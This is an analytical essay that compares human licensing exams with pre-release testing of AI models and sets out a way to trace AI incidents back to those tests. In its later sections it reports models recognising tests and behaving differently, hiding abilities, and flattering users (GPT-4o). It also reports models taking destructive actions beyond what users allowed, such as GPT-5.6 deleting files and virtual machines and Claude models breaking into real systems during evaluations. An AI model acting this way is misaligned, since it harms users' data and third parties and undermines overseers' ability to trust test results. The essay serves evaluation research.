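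The crash results came a year later, in *Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash* (2023). The study followed 16,914 drivers under 25 who had taken the virtual test on the day they passed the road test. The best class had a crash risk 10% below average (95% interval, 6% to 13%). The worst class, now labelled "Major Issues with Dangerous Behavior", had a risk 11% above average (1% to 22%). The differences remained after adjustment for age, sex and neighbourhood.

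The worst class has about 1.23 times the risk of the best (1.11 / 0.90). That is close to the 1.25 for failing Queensland's hazard perception test, although the Ohio figure compares only the best and worst classes. If the worst class made up 18% of new drivers, as the aggressive class did among applicants, it would account for only about 20% of crashes.

Age was at least as informative about crash risk as the virtual test. Drivers licensed at 18 had a crash risk 16% above average. However, range restriction may make the virtual test look weaker than it is, since everyone in the study had also passed the road test. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where several of the researchers worked, discloses that it licensed the technology to the company behind the test and that one co-author has an ownership interest in that company.

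A simulator might separate older drivers better, as road tests seem to. In ACRS's *Validation of a Virtual Driving Assessment*, an Australian study, 39 older adults completed both a simulated drive and a road assessment. The simulator correctly identified 67% of those who failed the road assessment and 79% of those who passed. With so few people, one or two different results would change those percentages noticeably. Another five volunteers withdrew because the simulator made them feel unwell, although the researchers had screened out people prone to motion sickness. A compulsory simulator test would need an alternative for people who react this way.

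### Pilot checks and flight 3407

Airline pilots take a proficiency check when they join a company, move to a new type of aircraft or become captains, and again at regular intervals, often in a simulator. The examiner may have them abandon a take-off, land after an engine failure or recover from the first signs of a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. If a pilot gets one item wrong, the examiner can sometimes let them repeat it and still pass. Pilots who fail usually retrain on the failed items and try again.

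*Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, shows how little a pilot's most recent pass can reveal. On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 was approaching Buffalo, New York, and neither pilot noticed that it was flying too slowly. The control column shook to warn of a stall. The captain pulled the column back when he should have pushed it forward. The aircraft stalled, and he then pulled against an automatic system that was pushing the nose down. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

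The captain had passed every check he needed to fly that night, but often not at the first attempt:

| Date | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 1991 | Instrument rating | Failed, then passed the same month |
| May 2002 | Commercial licence, single engine | Failed, then passed in June |
| April 2004 | Commercial licence, several engines | Failed the entire flight, then passed the same month |
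| October 2005 | First check at Colgan | Passed after repeating one item |
| October 2006 | Regular check at Colgan | Failed several items, then requalified in November |
| October 2007 | Promotion to captain | Failed, then passed the same month |
| Late 2008 | Move to the Q400, the aircraft that crashed | Passed |

The examiner on the last of these checks called his simulator performance "well above average", but a simulator instructor had found him very rough on the controls when recovering from unusual positions.

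One failed check is weak evidence of a problem, since between 9% and 29% of American applicants failed in 2008, depending on the licence or rating. But if every pilot had the same chance of failing and each result were independent, only about one pilot in 2,800 would fail all four government tests in the table at the first attempt. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the captain's results. Slow learning, poor training and trouble performing under stress could each have contributed, and the NTSB considered all three.

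An invented example shows why an old failure can outweigh a recent pass. Suppose weak pilots fail 40% of checks and sound pilots fail 10%. A weak pilot is then four times as likely as a sound one to fail a check and two thirds as likely to pass it, so it takes between three and four passes to offset one failure. A pass straight after coaching on the failed items is even weaker evidence of ability, because nearly everyone passes then. This assumes that ability stays roughly constant. If a pilot has improved, the recent results should count for more, and the NTSB saw signs that this captain had been improving on his previous aircraft.

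Hindsight also makes it easy to read too much into his record. The NTSB thought fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, though it couldn't tell how much. A month later, another Colgan crew also failed to notice that their aircraft was getting too slow. Those pilots did not crash, so few people have examined their test histories.

### What airlines now see

When the captain applied to Colgan in 2005, he disclosed one of his three failures. The law at the time required airlines to obtain five years of records from earlier employers, but it didn't explicitly cover failed government tests. A Colgan executive later said the company would have dismissed him if it had known his answer was incomplete. But his later failures, in 2006 and 2007, happened at Colgan, and the manager responsible for flight standards had not tracked his performance.

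The crash led to the Pilot Records Database, run by the American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under the FAA's *Pilot Records Database* (2021), airlines must review applicants' records before they start work as pilots, and the agency keeps the records for the pilot's life. The database includes summaries of failed applications for licences and ratings, as well as accidents, disciplinary action and failed drug tests, according to AVweb's *FAA Establishes Pilot Records Database*. Review of the FAA's own records became compulsory in December 2021, according to *N 8900.653*, an FAA notice to its inspectors.

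The database doesn't set a maximum number of failures. AIN's *The Double-edged Sword of the Pilot Records Database* (2024) says it is meant partly to prompt a conversation between the applicant and the airline, which can see the records only with the applicant's consent and for a limited time. The FAA had earlier resisted a fixed limit because it expected examiners to become reluctant to fail anyone close to it, so that some people would pass who should have failed. A permanent record could create a milder form of the same pressure, since examiners know that a failure will stay on it for decades.

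### Why nobody has settled the link with accidents

Many people in aviation believe that pilots who repeatedly fail tests have more accidents. Brooking, a flight examiner at New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority, says this is no secret and is a global phenomenon, but cites only the Colgan captain as evidence. Pilots with fewer past failures do tend to succeed more in airline training, but success there largely means passing more tests.

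The NTSB gives two accounts of the FAA's 2004 search for a link. In one, the FAA compared failed flight tests with enforcement actions and found a correlation that was "very low … less than one percent". In the other, it found no correlation with accident and incident records. Enforcement actions and accidents are different outcomes, since the FAA can penalise a pilot who has never damaged an aircraft. The NTSB had asked for a formal written report with the data and results, but had not received one when it wrote about the Colgan crash.

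Even if the FAA had used accidents, a correlation below 0.01 would not rule out a useful link, because accidents are rare. If one pilot in 1,000 has an accident, and the 5% of pilots with the worst test records have twice the risk of the rest, the correlation is only about 0.007.

Finding such a difference would take far more accidents than airlines have. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk in the worst 5% of pilots, researchers would need about 340 accidents. At ten relevant accidents a year, that would take 34 years, during which aircraft, training and tests would all change. Researchers could include private flying, where accidents are more common, but a link found among private pilots might not hold for airline crews.

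Errors that don't cause an accident are much easier to count. Many airlines collect data from routine flights to find departures from normal procedure, such as an approach flown too fast. The NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022) supports making these programmes compulsory, but warns that they depend on keeping the data confidential. An airline could compare each pilot's simulator results with the same pilot's errors in ordinary flights, and find out within a year or two whether the results predict the errors. It would still have to show that the kinds of error it counted lead to accidents.

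### Keyhole surgery, simulated and real

Surgery provides more frequent outcomes to study. The Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery certificate covers keyhole surgery, in which surgeons work through small cuts while watching a screen. Candidates take a written exam and do five timed tasks in a box fitted with a camera, including moving small objects between pegs, cutting a marked circle out of gauze and tying stitches. The American Board of Surgery began requiring the certificate from new general surgeons around 2010.

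The evidence that simulator skills transfer to real surgery is reasonably good. In a small randomised trial published in 2010, Gideon Sroka and colleagues found that trainees who practised the simulator tasks until they were proficient performed better in real operations than trainees who hadn't. Earlier research had also linked scores on the tasks to ratings of skill in the operating theatre.

There is much less evidence that the certificate predicts what happens to patients. The board's rule makes this hard to study because nearly all recently trained American general surgeons hold the certificate and many older ones don't. Simply comparing the two groups would also compare generations with different training and years of practice. A better study would test whether scores, including how narrowly surgeons passed, predict patient outcomes among surgeons who qualified at the same time.

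For *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2013), John Birkmeyer and colleagues asked 20 surgeons in Michigan to submit one video each of a gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity. At least ten other surgeons rated each video without knowing who was operating. Birkmeyer and colleagues then compared the ratings with the outcomes of 10,343 patients.

| Outcome | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter |
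|---|---|---|
| Complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Second operation | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmission | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Death | 0.26% | 0.05% |

Patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons had 2.8 times the complication rate of patients of the highest-rated quarter. This association is far stronger than any found for a driving test or for the internists' board exam, where the top and bottom quarters differed by 8% in mortality. But each quarter contained only five surgeons, so one unusual surgeon could have greatly affected the result. The surgeons had also volunteered and chosen their own videos. Most presumably picked an operation that went well, which makes it more striking that the raters could still tell the surgeons apart.

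However, in 2016 Christopher Scally and colleagues found no association between the same kind of ratings and another outcome patients cared about, how much weight they had lost a year after surgery. A surgeon's skill directly affects bleeding, leaks and infections in the first weeks, but later weight loss depends much more on the patient.

### Whether realism is enough

Birkmeyer's study doesn't by itself show that a test predicts better the closer it is to the real job, because it differed from the surgical certificate in other ways that could each explain part of its strong result. Experts judged the whole performance instead of timing set tasks and counting errors. The researchers used the full range of ratings instead of a pass or fail result, and compared them with common complications of the operation in the video. Nobody's licence depended on the rating, so the surgeons had less reason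 to rehearse for it.

The driving evidence also gives little support to the idea that realism alone makes a test more predictive. Ohio's simulated drive responds to the steering wheel and pedals, while Queensland's test uses video clips, but they separate drivers about equally well. These results come from different populations and comparisons, so they can't show that realism makes no difference. A fair test would give the same drivers the same hazards in two simulators, one more realistic than the other, and compare both scores with later crashes.

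At Colgan, how the company used the simulator mattered more than how realistic it was. Pilots knew a stall exercise was coming and flew it by hand. On the night of the accident, the stall warning came as a surprise, and the autopilot switched off at the same moment. The exercise also left out a switch setting that made the warning come earlier than usual. A pilot could do well on the exercise without showing how they would react when startled.

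Private pilots' tests have a similar problem. An examiner writing for the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) notes that candidates rarely fail the stall exercise, which they perform at cruising altitude. Most fatal losses of control, however, happen while a pilot is manoeuvring, including during take-off and landing.

The pass standard for airline pilots could encourage the wrong habit. It required them to recover from an approaching stall with as little loss of height as possible, mainly by adding power. Once an aircraft has fully stalled, the pilot has to lower the nose and accept losing height, and passing the check did not show whether a pilot would do this. The NTSB did not blame the training alone, because the captain should have recovered if he had applied his training properly.

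Some dangers do require a more realistic simulator. Airlines had left full stalls out of simulator training partly because the software didn't reproduce an aircraft's behaviour after a stall accurately enough. By 2005, NASA and Boeing had built a model that reproduced stall flight tests reasonably well. The NTSB recommended that airlines train pilots on full stalls that come without warning and disconnect the autopilot. Better software makes it possible to simulate such a stall, and the surprise lets an instructor see how the pilot reacts.

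## Judging whether the human record carries over to AI models

People who do worse on driving tests, medical exams and some simulator checks go on to have somewhat more crashes, patient deaths or complaints. AI models also take tests before release, so it is tempting to conclude that models with better results will cause fewer incidents. The inference needs several premises, which people who design human exams can often take for granted:

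- To pass, a candidate has to show something the examiner wants to see.
- The candidate acts during the test much as it will afterwards.
- Doing well on the questions asked is a sign of doing well on the ones left out.
- The candidate and the job stay roughly the same after the test.
- Each pass admits one candidate, so the examiner's mistakes average out.
- Preparing for the test makes the candidate better at the job, and not merely better at the test.

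### When a pass means the testers found nothing

A model passes a test of dangerous capability by failing to do what the testers ask, so careless testing can make the test easier to pass. If testers give a dangerous model confusing instructions, poor tools or too little time, it may pass, and its result will look just like a harmless model's. Careless testing has the opposite effect on a driving test, where learners have to show an examiner that they can steer, stop and park, and confusing instructions make some good drivers fail.

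Suppose a thorough team finds a dangerous ability in 90% of the models that have it, a hasty team finds it in 30%, and neither team ever finds it where it is absent. If a regulator starts out thinking a model is 50% likely to have the ability, a clean result should lower that to 9% if it comes from the thorough team, but only to 41% if it comes from the hasty one. Unlike a learner, who wants to show everything they can do, a developer in a hurry to release a model has little commercial reason to want testers to try harder.

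How hard testers need to try depends on the danger. Barnett and Thiergart argue that, for misuse, testers have to get more out of the model than any attacker could. Testers can have advantages, such as a copy without safety training, or permission to train the model further on the dangerous task. They lose those advantages if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or somebody steals them. A model acting on its own is harder to assess, because it might use abilities that no tester managed to draw out. Further training can sometimes bring out an ability a model is hiding, but it requires examples of the task done well, which people can't supply for skills beyond their own.

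Anthropic faced this problem when it argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. It based this partly on claims that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities and that alignment tests made severe hidden misalignment unlikely. Reviewers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk had been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

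That last doubt most weakens the case for using such a report as a gate. If a method would probably return "low" for a moderately dangerous model too, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the finding should hardly change a regulator's mind. The review was itself fairly light, relying only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

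METR's other reviews that year followed a similar pattern. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but noted that the alignment assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR would have been less confident if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident, and an evaluation before release cannot have that evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covered a different danger, that AI could automate research and speed it up too much. It found that Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of the tests, so Anthropic's finding about the model's capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

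An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also stops holding as those abilities grow. Similarly, if a driving examiner calls a learner safe because the car can't go above 15 miles an hour, that judgment no longer holds once the learner drives a faster car. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

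### Behaving for the examiner

Learner drivers know when they are being tested, and models can usually distinguish tests from real use too. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked a separate copy of the model whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying the model out or seeking help with schoolwork.

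A model that can recognize a test when asked may not reason about being tested while it works. Williams and colleagues so also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for "metagaming", or reasoning about oversight of the model. They found it in 62% to 76% of transcripts from alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. Explicit statements that the situation was an alignment test were rarer, appearing in 1.2% to 26.8% of the test transcripts and 0.018% of real conversations.

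Researchers know much less about whether this recognition changes what a model does. In the OpenAI study, automated monitors flagged it as affecting the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to score audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed or whether it improved.

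Learner drivers tend to drive more carefully when they know an examiner is watching, but an AI model may take less care during a test if it thinks nothing around it is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during evaluations after being told, wrongly, that they were in a simulation.

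The detection figures give a rough worst case for how much a traditional test could mislead. If a model misbehaved in 1% of the conversations it took to be real and never in those it took to be tests, and told them apart as well as GPT-5.2's copy did, it would misbehave in about 0.95% of real conversations but at most 0.011% of test conversations. The test would then understate the rate of misbehavior at least 86-fold. No study has found a model that consistently behaves this way, but a regulator who sees only the test results could not rule it out.

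A test might still be useful for comparing models even if they behave much better when tested. If two models misbehave in 2% and 1% of real conversations and each halves its rate under test, the results will be 1% and 0.5%, which are too low but in the right order. The order could be wrong if the worse model adjusts its behaviour more. Anthropic encourages its models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested, a property that cheema calls evaluation invariance. If a model had this property, recognising a test would not change its results.

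The driving record suggests that a test is less informative, but still useful, when people know they are being tested, since learners who failed repeatedly still crashed more often. Ability is much harder to fake than good conduct. A learner can put the phone away for half an hour but can't fake better lane control, and a model that solves a hard problem in a test has the ability to solve it. However, a model could hide a dangerous ability, whereas learners have no reason to hide how well they can drive.

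### From the test to the job

A short driving test can predict how someone will drive for years partly because a person's skills tend to go together. AI models are less consistent. Bengio and colleagues call their abilities "jagged" because a leading system may do very well at some difficult tasks and fail at other, simpler ones. This makes it riskier to infer how a model will do on questions the testers left out. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of other questions from the same set, but real attackers don't draw their tasks from that set.

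The work people ask a model to do also changes after the test. Williams and colleagues list new applications, outside tools, world events and seasonal habits among the possible causes. In their data, the frequency of a typical category of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI's updates to the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. For the categories whose frequency changed most, however, replacing the model made the bigger difference. A developer who tests a model once, with one set of instructions, is therefore measuring behaviour that may change within weeks even though the model itself stays the same.

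Drivers face new roads and new cars too, but they get safer quickly in their first months of driving alone. A released model doesn't become safer with practice unless its developer retrains it or adds protections, and meanwhile the people trying to misuse it are learning. Better tools can also make an unchanged model more dangerous, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo and memory flaws.

People must pass a licensing test before they drive alone, but developers often use a model inside the company before they release it. Barnett and Thiergart warn that training and internal use could cause a disaster if the model were powerful and misaligned. In a June progress report, METR (2026) judged that assessing a whole company at regular intervals looks much more promising for this kind of risk than assessing a single model when it goes public.

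### One pass for everybody

A driving examiner who wrongly passes someone licenses one dangerous driver, but a developer who wrongly passes a model exposes everyone who uses it to the same flaw. Suppose a test wrongly passes 10% of candidates. If 1,000 drivers take it separately, about 100 dangerous ones will get through, and the number will rarely be below 80 or above 120. If one model takes it and then fills 1,000 jobs, there is a 90% chance that none of the jobs goes to a dangerous candidate and a 10% chance that they all do. The expected number is 100 in both cases, but an insurer could plan for the drivers much more easily than for the model.

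Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each of them had one conversation a week with the same model, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about 70 times a week, even though it is too rare for most tests to catch.

Identical copies can also be easier to correct than people. If a thousand new drivers share a bad habit, somebody has to retrain all of them. A developer that finds a flaw in its hosted model can correct it for every user at once, and reports from millions of users may reveal the flaw sooner. The benefit depends on the harm being reversible and on the developer still controlling the copies, which it doesn't once it has published the weights.

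### Training towards the test

Coaching seemed to raise learners' test results in Britain's Driver2020 trial, but there was no sign that it reduced crashes. AI developers can train a model for a test far more intensively than any learner can prepare for one. They can generate thousands of similar questions, train the model on them, and test it again the same day.

The best evidence that such training does more than raise the score comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, AI agents looked for training methods that would improve a model's results on public safety benchmarks for ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not been optimising for and in audits that ran over several turns of conversation,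 so the improvement was more than memorised answers. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had practised on. But the new benchmark and the audits are still tests, and the study did not follow any model into ordinary use, the stage at which the British driving course showed no benefit.

A developer can also mislead itself without training on the test, by choosing the version that scores best. If it tests 20 versions of a model on 1,000 prompts each, and every version has a true failure rate of 1%, each should fail about 10 times. But by luck, the best-scoring version will typically fail only four or five times. If the developer publishes that score, the failure rate will look about half the true rate. Testing the chosen version on fresh prompts removes the error, provided nobody uses those prompts to choose again.

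### What testers can do with a model and not with a person

Crashes are so rare that even a perfect measure of a driver's risk would correlate only about 0.35 with a year of Ohio crash records. Testers can run as many trials on an AI model as their budget allows. If models' underlying rates of misbehavior varied as widely as the simulated drivers' crash rates, and the average model misbehaved ten times in the sample, a perfect measure of a model's risk would correlate about 0.95 with its recorded misbehavior.

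They can also review a model's past behavior in far more detail than any licensing agency could review a driver's. After finding the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, most of them from tests and training, for signs of internet access. It then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged, and found no further case of similar severity. Even a search on this scale can miss incidents, since a faster search weeks earlier had overlooked the transcripts containing the fourth one.

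Exact copying also avoids the range restriction that affected nearly all the research on human exams, at least for misbehaviour rates. A developer can run a rejected model on recorded conversations and count its bad answers without any reaching a user, but can only guess how many people those answers would have harmed.

The recorded conversations also make the test harder for a model to recognise, whereas the pilots at Colgan knew that a stall exercise was coming. In the deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues, the new model rewrote only the last reply in each conversation. All three of their measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use, and the method's forecasts of misbehaviour were informative, though sometimes far off. For the imaginary model that misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is testing it, such a simulation would show a misbehaviour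 rate of at least 0.86%, close to the true 0.95%.

Work that involves tools is harder to simulate, because a model that edits files or sends network requests during a test could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. A judge then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. The error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only copies of network services.

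None of this makes up for the small number of models. A million trials can measure one model precisely, but finding out whether test scores predict incidents requires comparing models. If the true correlation were 0.3, researchers would need about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Walshe and colleagues had data on 136,643 drivers in Ohio, while the OpenAI study covered four releases. The OpenAI study got more data from those releases by comparing 20 kinds of misbehaviour within them. This can show whether a test identifies a model's most common faults, but it is weaker evidence about which of two models is safer.

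### Which human findings still apply

There is no reason to expect the human figures to hold for language models, and it isn't clear whether the figures for models would be higher or lower. The 25% higher crash risk in Queensland and the 8% difference in patient mortality between American hospital doctors depend on how much people differ from one another and how much those differences affect driving or hospital care.

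Most of the benefit of keeping candidates out also disappears with AI models. Licensing fewer drivers, or licensing them later, reduces accidents, but a model does not improve while its release is delayed. People who can't use one model can often use another, much as patients need another doctor when a board rejects one. Delay can still help if others use the time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that a new model could exploit.

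Past performance is also weaker evidence for AI models than for people. The Colgan captain's early failures were informative because the same man was flying years later, whereas a new AI model is related to earlier models but is not the same system. Anthropic uses its experience with earlier models as evidence that new ones are unlikely to conceal severe misalignment, but it also says that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

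The findings about what to measure carry over much better. Medical exams predicted deaths within a week better than they predicted readmissions within a month, because the early outcomes depended more on what the exam covered. The same should be true of tests for AI models. A test of whether a model refuses to write malicious software ought to predict how often it writes such software for users, but there is little reason to expect it to predict whether the model will mislead users about its own work. The case for using the full score also applies to models, since reducing a score to pass or fail discards the same information whether a person or a model took the test.

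Supervisors' ratings of young doctors they had watched at work predicted patients' complaints but not deaths. The nearest equivalent for a model is a large sample of its ordinary work, which a developer can collect before release by rerunning real conversations. The warning about coaching applies more strongly to models than to human learners, because a developer can privately repeat most of its own tests as often as it likes and publish only the last result.

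## Tracing AI incidents back to the tests that came before them

There are too few AI models for researchers to correlate test scores with incidents, as they have done for drivers and doctors. But an investigator can trace a single incident back to the decision to release the system, much as the NTSB reviewed the Colgan captain's failed checks. A single case can show whether anyone tested for the harm and how the developer used the result, though not how often a test is wrong.

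### A procedure for tracing an incident

The investigator first has to establish which system failed, including the model's version, its standing instructions, its tools and the safeguards around it, and then find the release decision that covered it. The product's name may not identify the version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that, as of an August update, the name GPT-5.6 Sol covered a new model in ChatGPT and an older one in Codex, the company's coding tool. Futurism describes nearly a dozen lawsuits that blame another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, for delusions, self-harm and some deaths. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year, so anyone comparing those claims with the model's tests would have to find out which version each person used.

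The investigator next describes the harm in a sentence, preferably before looking at any test results, because in hindsight it is easy to find a test that seems related. The investigator then asks whether any test covered that harm, what the result was, and whether the developer changed the system between the test and the incident. If the developer responds to the incident by adding a test, the old tests probably had a gap, and running the new test on older models may show whether it would have detected the problem.

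The answers sort incidents into five groups:

| Group | What the investigator finds | What follows for the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Harm not tested | No test before release covered the harm | The tests had a gap, but the case is no evidence that their results were wrong |
| Tested and passed | A relevant test gave an acceptable result | The test was misleading, or the harm was too rare for it to detect |
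| Warning seen but release went ahead | A test or a tester had pointed to the problem | The test worked, and the developer accepted the risk or underrated it |
| System changed after the test | The developer had altered the model, its instructions or its tools | The pass no longer applied |
| Incident during testing itself | The harm happened before any release decision | A release gate came too late, and the testers' containment failed |

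Only the "tested and passed" cases are direct evidence against a test's accuracy, and even these may only show that a test run with no failures is weak evidence about rare ones.

Many incidents fit more than one group. Which one an investigator chooses often depends on how broadly they described the harm.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company could see the problem by 27 April and began to restore the earlier version on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

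The update generally scored well on OpenAI's stored sets of questions, and a small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but no test before release measured it. Some expert testers who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update.

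The live comparison was a poor check on flattery because people often like being flattered. It also relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had introduced the same kind of ratings as a reward in training, and a model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval. OpenAI thinks the new reward helped weaken the one that had been holding sycophancy back.

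If the harm is defined as excessive flattery, this case belongs under "harm not tested". An investigator who defined the harm as bad answers to people in distress might instead choose "tested and passed", because OpenAI did check how its models answered questions about suicide and health. The testers' unease also makes this a mild case of a warning seen, although their description, "slightly off", gave the company little to act on.

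OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block launches over behaviour problems even when it could not measure them perfectly. By the following summer, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) included simulated multi-turn conversations about mental health and emotional reliance. Those tests address the failure that OpenAI already knew about. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI acknowledges that some failures appear only in the full range of real use, and describes using a reasoning model to detect them from users' reactions.

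### GPT-5.6 and the deleted files

OpenAI had a much more specific warning before it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. It had run two kinds of test on whether the model would damage users' work, and the results gave different impressions.

In the standard test, the model had to finish a coding task without overwriting changes that testers had planted in the files. GPT-5.6 Sol preserved these changes slightly less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, but matched it on a score that also counted whether the model finished the task. In the other test, OpenAI simulated its own staff using the model and found that GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. When the company monitored real internal use, it saw increases of similar size. In one case, a user told the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so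 it wiped three others without asking.

OpenAI published the warning on 26 June, in a preview of the system card, and released the model generally on 9 July. Within days, users were reporting lost data. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a developer whose database tables the model had cleared and an investor, Matt Shumer, who lost almost all the files on his Mac. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company had looked into a handful of reports. He said most involved users who had given the model full access to their computer without a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can change. The model would try to change the setting that names the user's home folder and mistakenly delete the folder itself.

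This case belongs under "warning seen but release went ahead", although the warning and the accidents don't match exactly. The system card mainly described a model that was too persistent and interpreted its permissions too broadly, while Sottiaux described a slip. The card also mentioned carelessness with destructive actions, which covers both.

The decision to release may still have been reasonable. OpenAI judged that such actions were rare in absolute terms, told users to supervise the model on long tasks, and cautioned that its internal simulation did not directly measure safety for customers. A handful of reports also can't confirm the forecast that GPT-5.6 would overreach more often than GPT-5.5, because that would require the number of sessions and a comparable count for the older model. OpenAI later added safeguards and changed its documentation to steer developers towards safer permission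 settings, according to The Decoder.

### Grok and its new instructions

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting Nazi references on the social network X, sometimes without prompting. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the chatbot had changed its behaviour at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. By the next morning, the company had noticed undesired replies.

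xAI blamed the standing instructions that Grok received with each post. Willison (2025) quotes the three lines that the company identified. They told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. If the post was extremist, reflecting its tone could produce an extremist reply.

Earlier tests of the model were therefore no longer a good guide to its behavior once its instructions changed. xAI found the three lines responsible by experimenting with the instructions, so the fault was reproducible, and showing the updated chatbot a batch of hateful posts would probably have revealed it. A rule that requires testing only for new models would not have required that test.

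Musk explained it somewhat differently, saying that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts and so was open to manipulation. Testers can look for that weakness in the model itself. If it was the main cause, an investigator would need xAI's original test results to decide which group the case belongs in.

### Claude's four break-ins

The four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems all happened during cybersecurity exercises that test a model before release. In each exercise, the model's task was to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Because of a misconfiguration, the test machines had an open connection to the internet.

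| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems ran, then used a security company's leaked credentials | Argued that it was in a simulation and carried on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
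| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after losing access to its target | Tried to abort the task eight times, and otherwise treated the systems as part of the exercise |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, covered the first three incidents and called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed. By September Anthropic had changed its view. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with edits that made it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic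 concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

That revision changes what an investigator would conclude about the gate. The lesson from the July account is mostly to secure test machines, but according to the September account, Anthropic's alignment tests had also failed to reveal how reckless some of its models could be. The company says it had never run a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of realism and no legitimate solution. The specific behaviour therefore belongs under "harm not tested" as well as "incident during testing itself", although earlier system cards had described milder forms of it.

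Anthropic also had a weak warning about Mythos 5 before releasing it. The company trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

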